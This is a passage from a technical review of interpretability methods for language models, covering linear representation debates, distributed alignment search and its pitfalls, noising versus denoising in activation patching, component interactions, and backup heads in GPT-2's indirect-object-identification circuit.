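Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. A large positive Jᵢⱼ means that two features tend to be active together, as in capture, and a large negative one means that they tend not to be, as in tiling. Either is a sign that they belong to the same curve. Grouping features this way separated those for colours, weekdays and temperatures, but the comparison used only three features for each. Bhalla and colleagues describe such grouping as a workaround.

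### Do curves count as nonlinear?

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues separate the hypothesis's claim that features are directions from its claim that each feature has only one dimension. The circular representation of weekdays is a counterexample to the second claim. In 2024, Olah argued that the first claim matters more, and on that view a circle is a linear feature with two dimensions.

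Whether to call a circle linear is mostly a choice of words, but the shape affects which methods work. PCA can display a circle, a pair of probes can recover its coordinates, and patching activations in its plane can change which day the model outputs. Single regression probes, straight-line steering and labels for individual SAE features are less reliable because they assume one direction for each concept.

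A stricter test is whether replacing the activation's coordinates in some linear subspace changes one variable and leaves the others unchanged. Without the second condition, replacing the whole activation would pass the test for any variable. The character count in Haiku comes close to passing, since the intervention changed line breaks and removing the subspace had little effect on other predictions. The onion networks fail because every position shares the same directions.

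Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable in a nonlinear form. They counted the weekday circle as linear but multidimensional. The later experiments on months, numbers and line breaks aren't counterexamples, because their successful interventions all took place inside linear subspaces.

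This is only moderate evidence that language models have no such codes. Geiger and colleagues point out that most of the research assumes a linear transformation will reveal the relevant variables, so a nonlinear code could easily look like a failed experiment. Csordás and colleagues add that language models also have to fit a huge number of features into relatively few dimensions, the same constraint that may have produced the onion. But their larger networks used linear subspaces once they had enough room.

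A code that packs three features into a plane would also fail the strict test, even without any curves or changes of scale. No one yet knows whether a pretrained language model packs any of the features it uses this tightly.

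## Learned interventions that succeed without revealing the algorithm

Csordás and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS; Geiger et al., 2023) to look for linear subspaces in their GRUs. DAS learns which part of an activation to swap between two inputs, so it can find a variable spread across many neurons. But it can also learn a swap that produces the right outputs even though the network doesn't use the variable that way.

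### Matching a network to an algorithm

DAS is based on a theory called causal abstraction. According to this theory, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

For example, a network might receive two pairs of shapes and have to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm is

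L = (x₁ = x₂), R = (x₃ = x₄), answer = (L = R)

To test whether a trained network computes L, a researcher

1. picks a layer and an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation h as new coordinates φ(h), and reserves some of these coordinates for L;
2. takes a base input such as ▲▲●■, where L is true and R is false, and a source input such as ●▲■■, where L is false and R is true;
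3. works out the algorithm's answer for the base input with the source's value of L, which is "yes" because L and R are now both false;
4. runs the network on the base input, replaces the coordinates reserved for L with those from the source, converts the result back with φ⁻¹, and lets the later layers compute;
5. repeats this for many pairs, adjusting φ but not the network, until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

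The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of new pairs for which the answers match. In the example, the correct answer to both inputs is "no", so copying the source's answer would not produce the required "yes".

Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations. If L gets a single direction, with unit vector v, the swap produces

h′ = h_base + (v·(h_source − h_base)) v

Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work could not match this algorithm to groups of individual neurons in a trained network, but that rotating a layer was enough to reveal it.

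### A patch through a dormant pathway

Even a rotation leaves room for a misleading success. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network turns a number x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, and h₃ carries it. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ could change the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Now patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

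h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

y = 2·2 + 1 = 5

The output is what we would get by copying h₃, but h₃ still equals 1. The patch used the difference in h₁ to move h₂ away from zero, which no input to this network can do.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, using prompts that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end just before naming the person John is giving something to. The right answer is "Mary", and GPT-2 finds it partly through a signal about which name came first. They trained one DAS direction for this signal in the hidden units of an MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders, which should make GPT-2 prefer the wrong name. In the table, a drop of 100% means that the average preference for the right name disappears, and a larger drop reverses it.

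| Patched part | Drop in preference | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP layer turns 3,072 hidden units into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected from the output. Removing the disconnected part of the learned MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same change. Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, which is good evidence that this layer does not normally pass on the signal.

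Alternatively, the layer may contain two working pathways that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because they expect similar directions in every MLP layer between two components that exchange a signal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. They applied the test to h₃ in the three-unit network. Removing the disconnected part of its direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

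That calculation leaves the vector with a length of 0.45. The formula for a swap requires a length of 1, and rescaling the vector brings the output back to 5, so h₃ passes the test after all. But the misleading direction also passes, because this network has a single output and the connected part of both directions points along (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the three-unit network, although it can be informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer has 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small example, since rotating the hidden layer can give the misleading direction the role of h₃.

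Wu and colleagues also count 4.2% wrong answers as finding nothing. When they repeated the experiment, IIA was about 4% for the MLP layer and 70% for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent drop of nearly half still matters, because three such components together would change the answer. But both groups agree that this MLP layer contributes little to the signal, so they disagree mostly about what to call the direction.

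In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may only have learned to return one particular answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In GPT-2, a single direction had more effect than the whole MLP activation that contained it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ = h_source − h_base, and let w be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, swapping along a unit vector v has the effect

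e(v) = (v·w)(v·Δ)

The effects of copying the activation along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions is opposite.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and copying only the perpendicular component has an effect of −0.21. If w is (0, 1) instead, the input changes only a coordinate that the output ignores. Copying the whole activation then has no effect, but copying the component along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, which is another example of the dormant pathway.

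DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect and so favours these halfway directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has the same effect as changing the input. The DAS direction had three times that effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model, on a movie-review task. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the effect of changing the input removed most of the excess.

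A direction with a large effect isn't necessarily wrong. Intervening on the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than intervening on the whole residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues judged the direction faithful after further experiments on the heads that read it. But the larger effect is not evidence that the direction isolates the signal more cleanly.

### Why a flexible map can fit any algorithm

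The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear, and no rotation can separate the positions in an onion representation. A researcher who suspects a nonlinear code might therefore allow any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a map always exists, for any algorithm that solves the task, if

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
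- no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer;
- from every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task on every input.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost surely give every input its own activations, if we ignore rounding.

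The map in the proof works like a lookup table. Since each input x has its own activation, φ can rewrite that activation as a code with two parts: the value of the algorithm's variable and a record that identifies x. Swapping in the variable from another input x′ gives a code with the value for x′ and the record of x. If the two values differ, no input produces this code, so we can choose φ⁻¹ to map it to an activation from which the later layers give the algorithm's answer. Each such code can have its own activation, because if one answer scores strictly highest at some activation, it also does so at infinitely many activations nearby. If the two values are the same, the code is that of x, and the network already gives the right answer.

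The same procedure works for an algorithm that compares the pairs one at a time and for one that compares both at once. So we can't tell from a perfect IIA which one the network uses, unless we restrict φ. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

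Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps, using reversible neural networks for φ. They first tested these maps on a three-layer MLP doing the task with two pairs. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm with L and R fell substantially in the third layer, so the variables seemed to be in the earlier layers. With flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer suggested that the variables were in the earlier layers.

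On an MLP with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from that copy. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the activations did seem to encode the object.

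The second test used the name-prediction task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's variable recorded whether the repeated name was the first or the second. Flexible maps reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialized models of every size. After training, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters could do the task, but the maps also aligned the algorithm with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, although less accurately than with the untrained ones.

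Those models could not predict the names by themselves, so the successful interventions must have relied on computation in the map. An untrained transformer still passes on information about the prompt, and φ is a neural network that can learn to use it. The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes a network that already solves the task.

Linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, but a sufficiently flexible map can find a variable that the network doesn't use.

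### Limits on the map and random baselines

One compromise is to increase the map's complexity gradually and see how complex it must be to succeed. Sutter and colleagues tried this on the 410-million-parameter model at different stages of training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly from the start. Maps with one or two layers scored perfectly only later in training, and the linear map's score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

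This makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. Choosing a cut-off for the map's complexity raises the same problem as choosing how powerful a probe may be.

An untrained network with the same architecture is a useful baseline. If the map does equally well there, its score on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. Equal scores aren't evidence against the algorithm either, because both may be at the ceiling. For the two smallest Pythia models, the map scores higher on the untrained network than on the trained one. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, and that this makes information harder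 to extract with the map.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Testing on new examples helps only if they differ enough from the training data. The flexible maps in the main experiments did well on held-out prompts, but IIA was low when the training and test prompts had no names in common, so they had not captured a general variable for the order of the names.

In their reply to Sutter and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are even willing to say that the network implements the algorithm under such a map, because the map lets a researcher control the output. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing L and R, we should expect the child to solve it with arrows too, provided the child can tell "up" from "down". We would have no reason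 to expect this if the child used a lookup table for shapes and faces.

The difficulty of learning a map does little to rule out interventions that succeed without revealing the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues also write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps, but that is true only of the algorithm that copies the first object. Their argument about prediction is stronger. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle variations of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

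Testing a learned map on new names doesn't always show whether the network uses a shared variable. The map may fail because it had too few names to learn from, or because the network treats the new names differently. Success would be good evidence of a shared variable, but it wouldn't rule out a dormant pathway that works for all the names.

### Keeping patched activations within the normal range

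In the lookup-table proof, every swap that changes the variable creates an activation the network never produces on its own. The patch in the three-unit network does too, since h₂ is normally zero. So it seems natural to reject interventions that take activations outside their normal range.

A strict rule that patched activations must stay within the normal region would exclude most patching. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that some swap of coordinates will produce an activation outside the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. The paper also reports shifts away from the normal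 distribution in experiments with three common methods, including a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to swap.

Some of these shifts are harmless, for example if the later layers ignore them. Others activate a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has to recognise class A. One of its hidden units computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

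The normal activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit is zero for all four. To turn a class B activation into class A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and raises the unit's value to 0.5. The network then outputs A, but only because of this unit, which it never uses to recognise normal class A activations.

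A large distance between patched and normal activations can be a sign of this problem. Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of normal activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering IIA. In simulated data, maps trained only with this penalty transferred better to new classes than maps trained only on the network's answers.

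A small shift can still cross a threshold and switch on a silent unit, so the penalty reduces the risk without removing it. Grant and colleagues used only linear maps and did not test whether the penalty would prevent a flexible map from fitting an algorithm to an untrained network.

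## Why patching one component at a time misses joint effects

Researchers often rank attention heads and MLP layers by patching them one at a time. Patching a whole component requires no fitting, so it avoids the problem with learned swaps, which can mislead because the map has too much freedom. But each component's score depends on what the rest of the network is doing during the patch, so the ranking can miss components that matter only in combination.

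### Noising and denoising

A patching experiment usually compares a clean prompt, which the network completes correctly, with a corrupted prompt that changes something the answer depends on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions. In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt and copies in a component's activation from the corrupted run. If the network no longer gives the right answer, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and copies in the clean activation. If the right answer returns, the clean activation was sufficient to restore it.

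Let Y(rest, S) be the output when the rest of the network starts from one prompt and component S gets its activation from another. Then

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Three toy networks show how much the two can differ. Each has two inputs, A and B, which equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The OR network outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, the AND network outputs 1 only if both are, and the third network outputs their sum. The table shows the effect of patching A.

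| Network | Clean run | A noised | A denoised | Corrupted run | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The results for B are the same. Someone who used only noising on the OR network would conclude that neither input matters, although the output depends entirely on those two inputs. Someone who used only denoising on the AND network would make the same mistake.

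Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Denoising the head doesn't restore it, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron does, because its clean activation already reflects both words. A researcher who relied on denoising would therefore find the neuron but miss the head that supplies "Nobel" to it.

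### The interaction inside a noising score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the gap between the two measures as a separate quantity:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, following one convention in the statistics of causation. (Under another convention, "natural indirect effect" refers to denoising.)

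For OR, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so a denoising effect of 1 becomes a noising effect of 0. For AND, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so a denoising effect of 0 becomes a noising effect of 1. For the sum, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the two effects are equal. A negative interaction means the component matters less when the rest of the network has clean inputs, for instance because another component can do the same job. A positive interaction means the component matters more when the rest has clean inputs, because its effect depends on the other components.

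"Pure" here means that only paths through the component carry information from the clean prompt. Denoising is not a truer measure of a component's importance than noising, because swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns each measure into the other with its sign reversed and leaves the interaction the same. Denoising also gives both inputs of the AND network a score of zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same failure in GPT-2, where denoising missed heads whose contribution depends on other heads.

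The size of the interaction depends on how the researcher measures the output. Suppose two components each add 2 to the difference between a model's logits (raw scores) for the right and wrong answers, and this difference starts at 0. The effects add up on the logit scale, so there is no interaction. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of the right one is 50% with neither component, 88% with either one alone and 98% with both. The interaction is then 98 − 88 − 88 + 50 = −28 percentage points, and the components look partly redundant. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust logit differences most, partly because contributions to the residual stream combine almost linearly on that scale.

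### The route around a patched component

Interaction would disappear if a component carried everything that differs between the two prompts. In a transformer, the residual stream always provides a route around it. Just after a component writes to the stream, later layers receive

z = r + h

where h is the component's output and r is everything else. For an attention head, r includes the stream entering its layer and the outputs of the other heads in that layer. For an MLP, r is the stream that the MLP itself reads. Patching replaces h but leaves r as it was, so the later layers have to process a mixture of two prompts.

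Let Ψ stand for the whole computation from z to the output measure, and let h′ and r′ be the corrupted values. The four runs then give Ψ(r + h), Ψ(r′ + h), Ψ(r + h′) and Ψ(r′ + h′). With δ_M = h − h′ and δ_B = r − r′ for the two changes, Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

The matrix H̄ contains the second derivatives of Ψ, which measure how quickly its slope changes, averaged over the parallelogram with the four values of z as its corners. It follows that

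|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the greatest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram)

In one dimension, let Ψ(z) = z² and suppose both corrupted values are zero. The interaction is then (δ_M + δ_B)² − δ_M² − δ_B² = 2δ_Mδ_B. The factor 2 is the second derivative of z², and doubling either change doubles the interaction.

If the joint effect of the two changes equals the sum of their separate effects, the interaction is zero, however large the changes are. This is always true when Ψ is linear. It is also true when a nonlinear Ψ processes the two changes separately and adds the results, for example with one neuron that reads only the component and another that reads only the rest.

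The formula gives an upper limit, so large changes allow a large interaction but don't guarantee one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested six attention heads in GPT-2 small by gradually moving each head's activation from its clean value to its corrupted value. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

### How often the rankings disagree

To see whether the interaction matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several language models by each measure. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The name-prediction task is the one with Mary and John. In the year task, the model continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32.

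| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name prediction | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Year | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name prediction | Unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name prediction | Unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
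| Year | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two name-prediction results for GPT-2 small come from the same network doing the same task, so the choice of corrupted prompt alone can determine whether the measures agree. This fits the curvature bound, because similar prompts produce small changes in activations. It also explains why noising and denoising gave nearly equal effects in a 2020 study of a gender-bias dataset, where the corrupted prompts differed from the clean ones by a single pronoun. The researchers in that study assumed that there was no interaction.

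Low Spearman correlations, such as 0.10, don't prove that the measures disagree about which heads matter most. Most heads have almost no effect on a given task, and Spearman's correlation gives their order as much weight as the order of the important heads. In GPT-2 small, however, the measures also disagree about heads with large effects.

Using only very similar prompts hides some components. If two prompts differ only in that the names are swapped, both still contain a repeated name. A head that only detects the repetition has the same activation in both, so patching it changes nothing in either direction. Using unrelated names removes the repetition, so patching reveals both the head and the interaction. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a network and a wide range of corrupted prompts for confirming a proposed circuit.

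Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest reporting the interaction as a finding in its own right. This takes fairly little compute for single components, because all components can share the same clean and corrupted runs. Each component needs two patched runs per pair of prompts instead of one.

### Benchmarks with almost no interaction

Researchers test circuit-finding methods on networks whose algorithm they already know, such as those made with *Tracr* (2023), which compiles human-readable programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in 129 of these compiled programs. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

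The compiler stores each variable of a program in its own perpendicular subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if a later operation combines the patched variable with another that also differs between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts. Most programs never do this in a way that affects the result, so the effect of patching several variables together equals the sum of their separate effects.

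A method that scores components one at a time can therefore do well on most of these compiled programs and still miss joint effects in a language model. These programs are useful for catching methods that fail on easy cases. The *Tracr* paper describes such evaluations as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

The programs came from the repository of *InterpBench* (2024), a benchmark that also contains 85 transformers trained to follow circuits from compiled models. The trained transformers have more attention heads than the compiled models, including some outside the circuit, and each head is smaller. The result for 99 of 129 programs applies only to the compiled versions, and the trained transformers may well have more interaction between components.

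### Effects of whole sets

A circuit is a set of components, and researchers usually test one by patching many components at once. Scores for single components need not predict the result. For two components,

effect of noising both = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

In the OR network, this gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, and in the AND network, 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. The signs are the reverse of those for the single-component interaction. Here a positive value means the components overlap, so each matters more once the other is gone.

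Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that two MLP layers of GPT-2 small overlap in this way on the year task. They replaced each layer's output with its average over prompts whose starting year ended in 01. Replacing one layer's output lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and replacing the other's lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects.

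Earlier researchers described the first few MLP layers as a chain in which each layer mostly relies on the ones before it. In a chain, removing an early layer also removes part of a later layer's input, so the cross-interaction should be negative. It was negative for four of the six pairs among the first four layers. The two positive pairs both involved the third layer, which suggests that its function partly overlaps with its neighbours'.

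With more than two components, every group adds a term of its own:

effect of noising a set = sum of single effects + sum over pairs + sum over triples + …

A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, and none of their interaction terms can safely be left out. Suppose that a network outputs 1 if at least one of three inputs is 1, that all three start at 1, and that noising sets an input to 0. Noising any one or two inputs has no effect, but noising all three changes the output from 1 to 0. This effect comes entirely from the three-way interaction, so a search through all pairs would miss it.

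Noising more components can do less damage. A known circuit for the name-prediction task in GPT-2 small contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised those 26 heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they noised all 144, it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped slightly while the circuit was intact, but pushed towards the wrong name once it was noised.

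Joint effects complicate the usual test of a circuit, called faithfulness, in which researchers patch everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the circuit can support the behaviour on its own, but the rest of the network might still have an effect if the circuit were damaged.

### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers have long discussed the problem that the OR network poses. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined.

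In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's matters only if she misses or doesn't throw. Some attention heads in language models similarly serve as backups, taking over when researchers remove the heads that normally perform a task.

Mueller argues that redundancy is much more common in neural networks than in everyday life. A layer has many neurons acting at once, and researchers can often remove a large share of a network's weights without hurting its performance much. Even partial redundancy can make single-component scores understate a joint effect. Suppose two neurons each contribute 0.9 to a later quantity that can't rise above 1. Noising one lowers the quantity by 0.1 and noising both lowers it by 1, so the individual scores add up to only a fifth of the joint effect. Researchers commonly draw circuits by keeping only components whose effect exceeds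 some threshold, so they may leave out both neurons.

More varied data can reveal some of these causes. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help the model predict the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions the two may always be active together, but a wider set would include cases where only one is active.

Patching one component at a time makes the search faster but can miss some components. Mueller argues that these omissions may not be random, since networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. A method that misses redundant components would then give a biased picture of what the network computes.

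Mueller also warned in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each can be detected on its own. In the year task, for example, scoring the two MLP layers separately understated their joint effect by about a fifth, but would still have revealed both layers.

### Patching in both directions

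Mueller, like Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends combining noising and denoising. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, applied this advice to sort the connections between components. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to "adder" gates like the sum network.

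They added this procedure to three circuit-finding methods and tested it on GPT-2 small with three tasks. For the same number of connections, removing a circuit found in both directions hurt task performance more than removing one found by noising alone. The circuits found in both directions also varied less between random seeds. They were no better at reproducing the full model's output, which makes sense because an OR gate needs only one working input.

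The sorting requires the noising and denoising circuits to be about the same size, since otherwise adder connections end up in the wrong group. Chen and colleagues also derived their rules for gates connected directly to the output. When one gate feeds another, both directions can fail at once. Take

y = (A AND B) OR (C AND D)

with all four inputs at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising A has no effect, because C and D still produce a 1. Denoising A has no effect either, because B is still 0. The interaction for A is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. By symmetry, every input scores zero on all three measures, although together they determine the output completely. An interaction of zero is therefore not enough to show that single-component scores are safe.

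A greedy search does somewhat better. It noises components in turn and leaves each one noised if the output doesn't change. Starting with A, it would discard A and B and keep C and D. C and D produce the right output by themselves, but they are only half of the mechanism. A search that started with C would keep only A and B.

### The cost of searching through sets

Testing every set of components would solve the problem, but there are too many sets. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, about 487,000 triples and roughly 2 × 10⁴³ sets in all. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) studied joint effects among only ten of these heads, which have 1,024 subsets, and the experiment took about 21 minutes on one processor. Pairs of heads with the same role were mostly redundant, while a pair whose functions build on each other mostly worked in combination.

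Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that even patching one component at a time can be too slow for the largest models. A common shortcut estimates all the single effects at once by multiplying each component's change in activation by the output's gradient. This is much faster, but it treats the network as linear, so it also misses interactions between components.

Researchers can narrow the search if they already know part of the circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) first remove the known components, then measure how much the effect of removing each remaining candidate grows. For u candidates and s known components, this takes about 2u patched runs, while testing each candidate with each known component takes about u × s. The change in a candidate's effect also includes its interactions with every group of known components, which pairwise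 tests miss, as well as with each one separately.

Gong and colleagues proved that no score based on a component's activation, gradient and individual effect in the intact network can always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. A completely inactive backup can match an irrelevant component on all three measures and differ only once the researcher removes the component it backs up. It is hard to know which component to remove first. In cases of preemption, the active component usually has a visible effect, which gives the researcher a starting point. When causes are overdetermined, there may be no visible effect to start from.

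Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose learning which sets of heads to test. Their method scores each head, draws sets that favour high-scoring heads, and patches all the heads in a set together. It then uses gradients to raise the scores of heads that contribute to large joint effects. The sets start large and shrink during training, which helps to separate the heads that matter from those that were only drawn in the same sets.

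On Llama-3.1-8B, the learned search took 14–16 minutes for the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for noising all the heads one at a time. At the same speed per patch, testing every pair of the model's 1,024 heads would take about 34 days. On the two smaller models in the study, the learned search was two to eight times slower than noising single heads.

The gain in accuracy was small on average. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, the learned search with one setting per model scored 0.65, and single-head noising scored 0.64. These scores measure how strongly removing a few top-ranked heads disrupted the task. After subtracting the damage to other tasks, the averages were 0.48 and 0.47. So on most of these tasks, patching heads one at a time found a set to remove that was nearly as good. The difference was larger in the worst of the fifteen cases, where the adjusted scores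 were 0.21 and 0.12.

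## Backup components and self-repair in a language-model circuit

The name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small is the standard example of components that can substitute for one another. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called the task indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

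### The 26 heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. Wang and colleagues sorted 26 heads into seven groups, three of which share the first row here:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, previous token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
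| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads detect the same repetition indirectly, using information that the previous token heads copied from the first "John" to the word after it. The S-inhibition heads then carry the result to the end of the prompt, where the network predicts the next word.

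Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that write the answer by measuring each head's direct effect on the output. They replaced one head's contribution to the final output with its value from a prompt containing three unrelated names, and left the other heads' contributions unchanged. L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 pushed the output strongly towards the right name. When they simulated one of these heads attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. L10H7 and L11H10, the negative name movers, had large effects in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads limit the loss from confident mistakes.

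### Removing the name movers as a group

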